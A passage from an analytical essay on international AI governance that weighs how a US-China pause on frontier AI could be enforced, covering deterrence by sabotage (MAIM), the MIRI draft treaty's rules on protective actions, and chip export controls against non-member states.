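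Holding switches doesn't help the two governments settle whether a breach has happened. Friedman sees a related problem within each country, where independent evaluators would provide technical judgement but not the legal authority for an agency to act or a procedure for hearing the accused. In his view, the plan also assumes that Washington can command its companies as Beijing does and that China can be as open to audit as the United States. The plan's supporters can reply that constant contact between officials would resolve many disputes before anyone considered using a switch, which seems plausible for misunderstandings but less so for a deliberate breach.

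### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would first covertly disrupt the rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres only as a last resort. They believe the conditions for MAIM largely exist already. To keep it stable, they recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent.

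MAIM could enforce a treaty, though it does not need one. It also avoids the weakness of threatening to resume development, because sabotage stops the dangerous project instead of starting a second one. Sabotage becomes more attractive to a government the more it fears a race.

Suppose sabotage would certainly restore a joint pause, but might start a war that destroyed everything a government values. Under Gan's original payoffs, the government would prefer sabotage to restarting if the chance of war was below 56%. If it valued survival at 9 instead of 1, it would prefer sabotage to waiting if the chance was below 27%. These results depend on Gan's illustrative inputs, and no responsible leader should accept such odds, but they suggest that a frightened government could persuade itself to attack.

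Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see an advantage in mutual deterrence because, unlike a race, it slows both sides down, but they object that deterrence may not last. AI could help developers defend their systems against cyberattacks and other sabotage, and better surveillance could make covert operations harder. If missile strikes were the only threat left, the situation would be dangerously unstable. Governments could respond by agreeing to leave certain systems open to disruption, as Plan A's switches would. Developers would then also have to protect those systems from criminals and other states.

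A state also has to find a project before sabotaging it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires each side to be able to see and disrupt enough of the other's work. MAIM therefore needs much of the same monitoring as an agreement. Without agreed limits, the two governments would also have to guess which projects would provoke an attack.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents for sabotage, with mixed results. The Allies destroyed heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research, but the German programme was probably far from a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, yet Iran had installed about 19,000 by 2013. American attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme did not stop the country from building weapons. Sabotage can gain time, which might be enough if the saboteur uses it to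 negotiate or prepare another response.

The MIRI draft would make such attacks lawful among its members. Its Protective Actions, which include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes, must be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at preventing superintelligence. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force against such a threat anyway, so stating the rules strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to recognise.

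Those rules have a worrying gap because the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which existing companies have already carried out, would therefore meet that part of the test for using force. Proportionality should rule out bombing a data centre over such a run, but the attacker judges that first, and the United States or China could veto a ruling against its own attack. The promise not to retaliate is also weak protection, because a nuclear-armed country that lost a data centre to a missile might well ignore it.

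Force can also destroy the evidence that inspectors need. After the June 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July. The agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. A strike on a known AI data centre might similarly leave the attacker unable to find chips or copies of the model that had been moved elsewhere.

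### States outside the agreement

A country that never joins an agreement can't breach it, but it can still develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

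An outsider's AI project can also damage the agreement before the project succeeds. MIRI warns that members might secretly move research to the outsider's country, and that even a few experienced researchers could greatly help a small programme. If members doubted that they could stop the project, they might abandon their own pause and race against it. Companies in member states would complain about foreign competitors with lower safety costs.

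Under MIRI's proposal, countries that join would get access to supervised computing power, and poorer ones would receive technical help and pay less towards monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and would block those countries from buying advanced chips or the machines that make them. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and would offer former AI developers paid work on safer projects. If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A country that left the coalition would face the same measures after a 12-month period in which it had to help neutralise its large computing clusters.

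Control of chips is the strongest part of this plan. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all the processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only producer of the most advanced lithography machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need. China is building its own versions of these industries, but if it joined a coalition with the United States and its allies, an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy chips. The draft is stricter about factory equipment than about chips, even in trade between members, because chips last only a few years but a factory can keep making them after its owner has left the agreement.

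An export ban does not remove chips that outsiders already own. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the 15 million that existed in January 2026, stayed outside the agreement and were all used for one project. The table gives estimates of how long they would take to match a training effort of 4 × 10^28 FLOP, the figure from the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario.

| Progress in algorithms | All chips keep working | A third of the chips fail each year |
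|---|---|---|
| None | 21 years | Never |
| A tenth of the historical rate | 11 years | Never |
| The historical rate, threefold a year | 3 years | 4 years |

Chip control is enough in this example if algorithms improve slowly, because the outsider's old chips wear out before they finish. If algorithms improve at the historical rate, losing chips delays the outsider by only about a year. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but expects that a country with few chips would need many years to get there. That is reasonable if the country has to make the discoveries itself, but less so if researchers elsewhere keep publishing them. The restrictions on research therefore matter as much as the factories.

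The calculation also shows why countries with many chips should join at the beginning. A small country with a few thousand chips could do little for a long time, even if it refused every inspection, but a country with several hundred thousand would need an early offer, such as a role on the council or continued supplies for approved uses.

MIRI points to the treatment of Iran and North Korea as examples of how a coalition could deal with holdouts. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The coalition against it also weakened. China and Russia supported UN sanctions for years, but in 2022 they vetoed new ones, and in 2024 Russia ended the mandate of the experts who monitored the existing ones. A holdout with a powerful ally on the AI agreement's council could hope for the same protection, particularly if US-China relations had worsened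 since the two countries signed.
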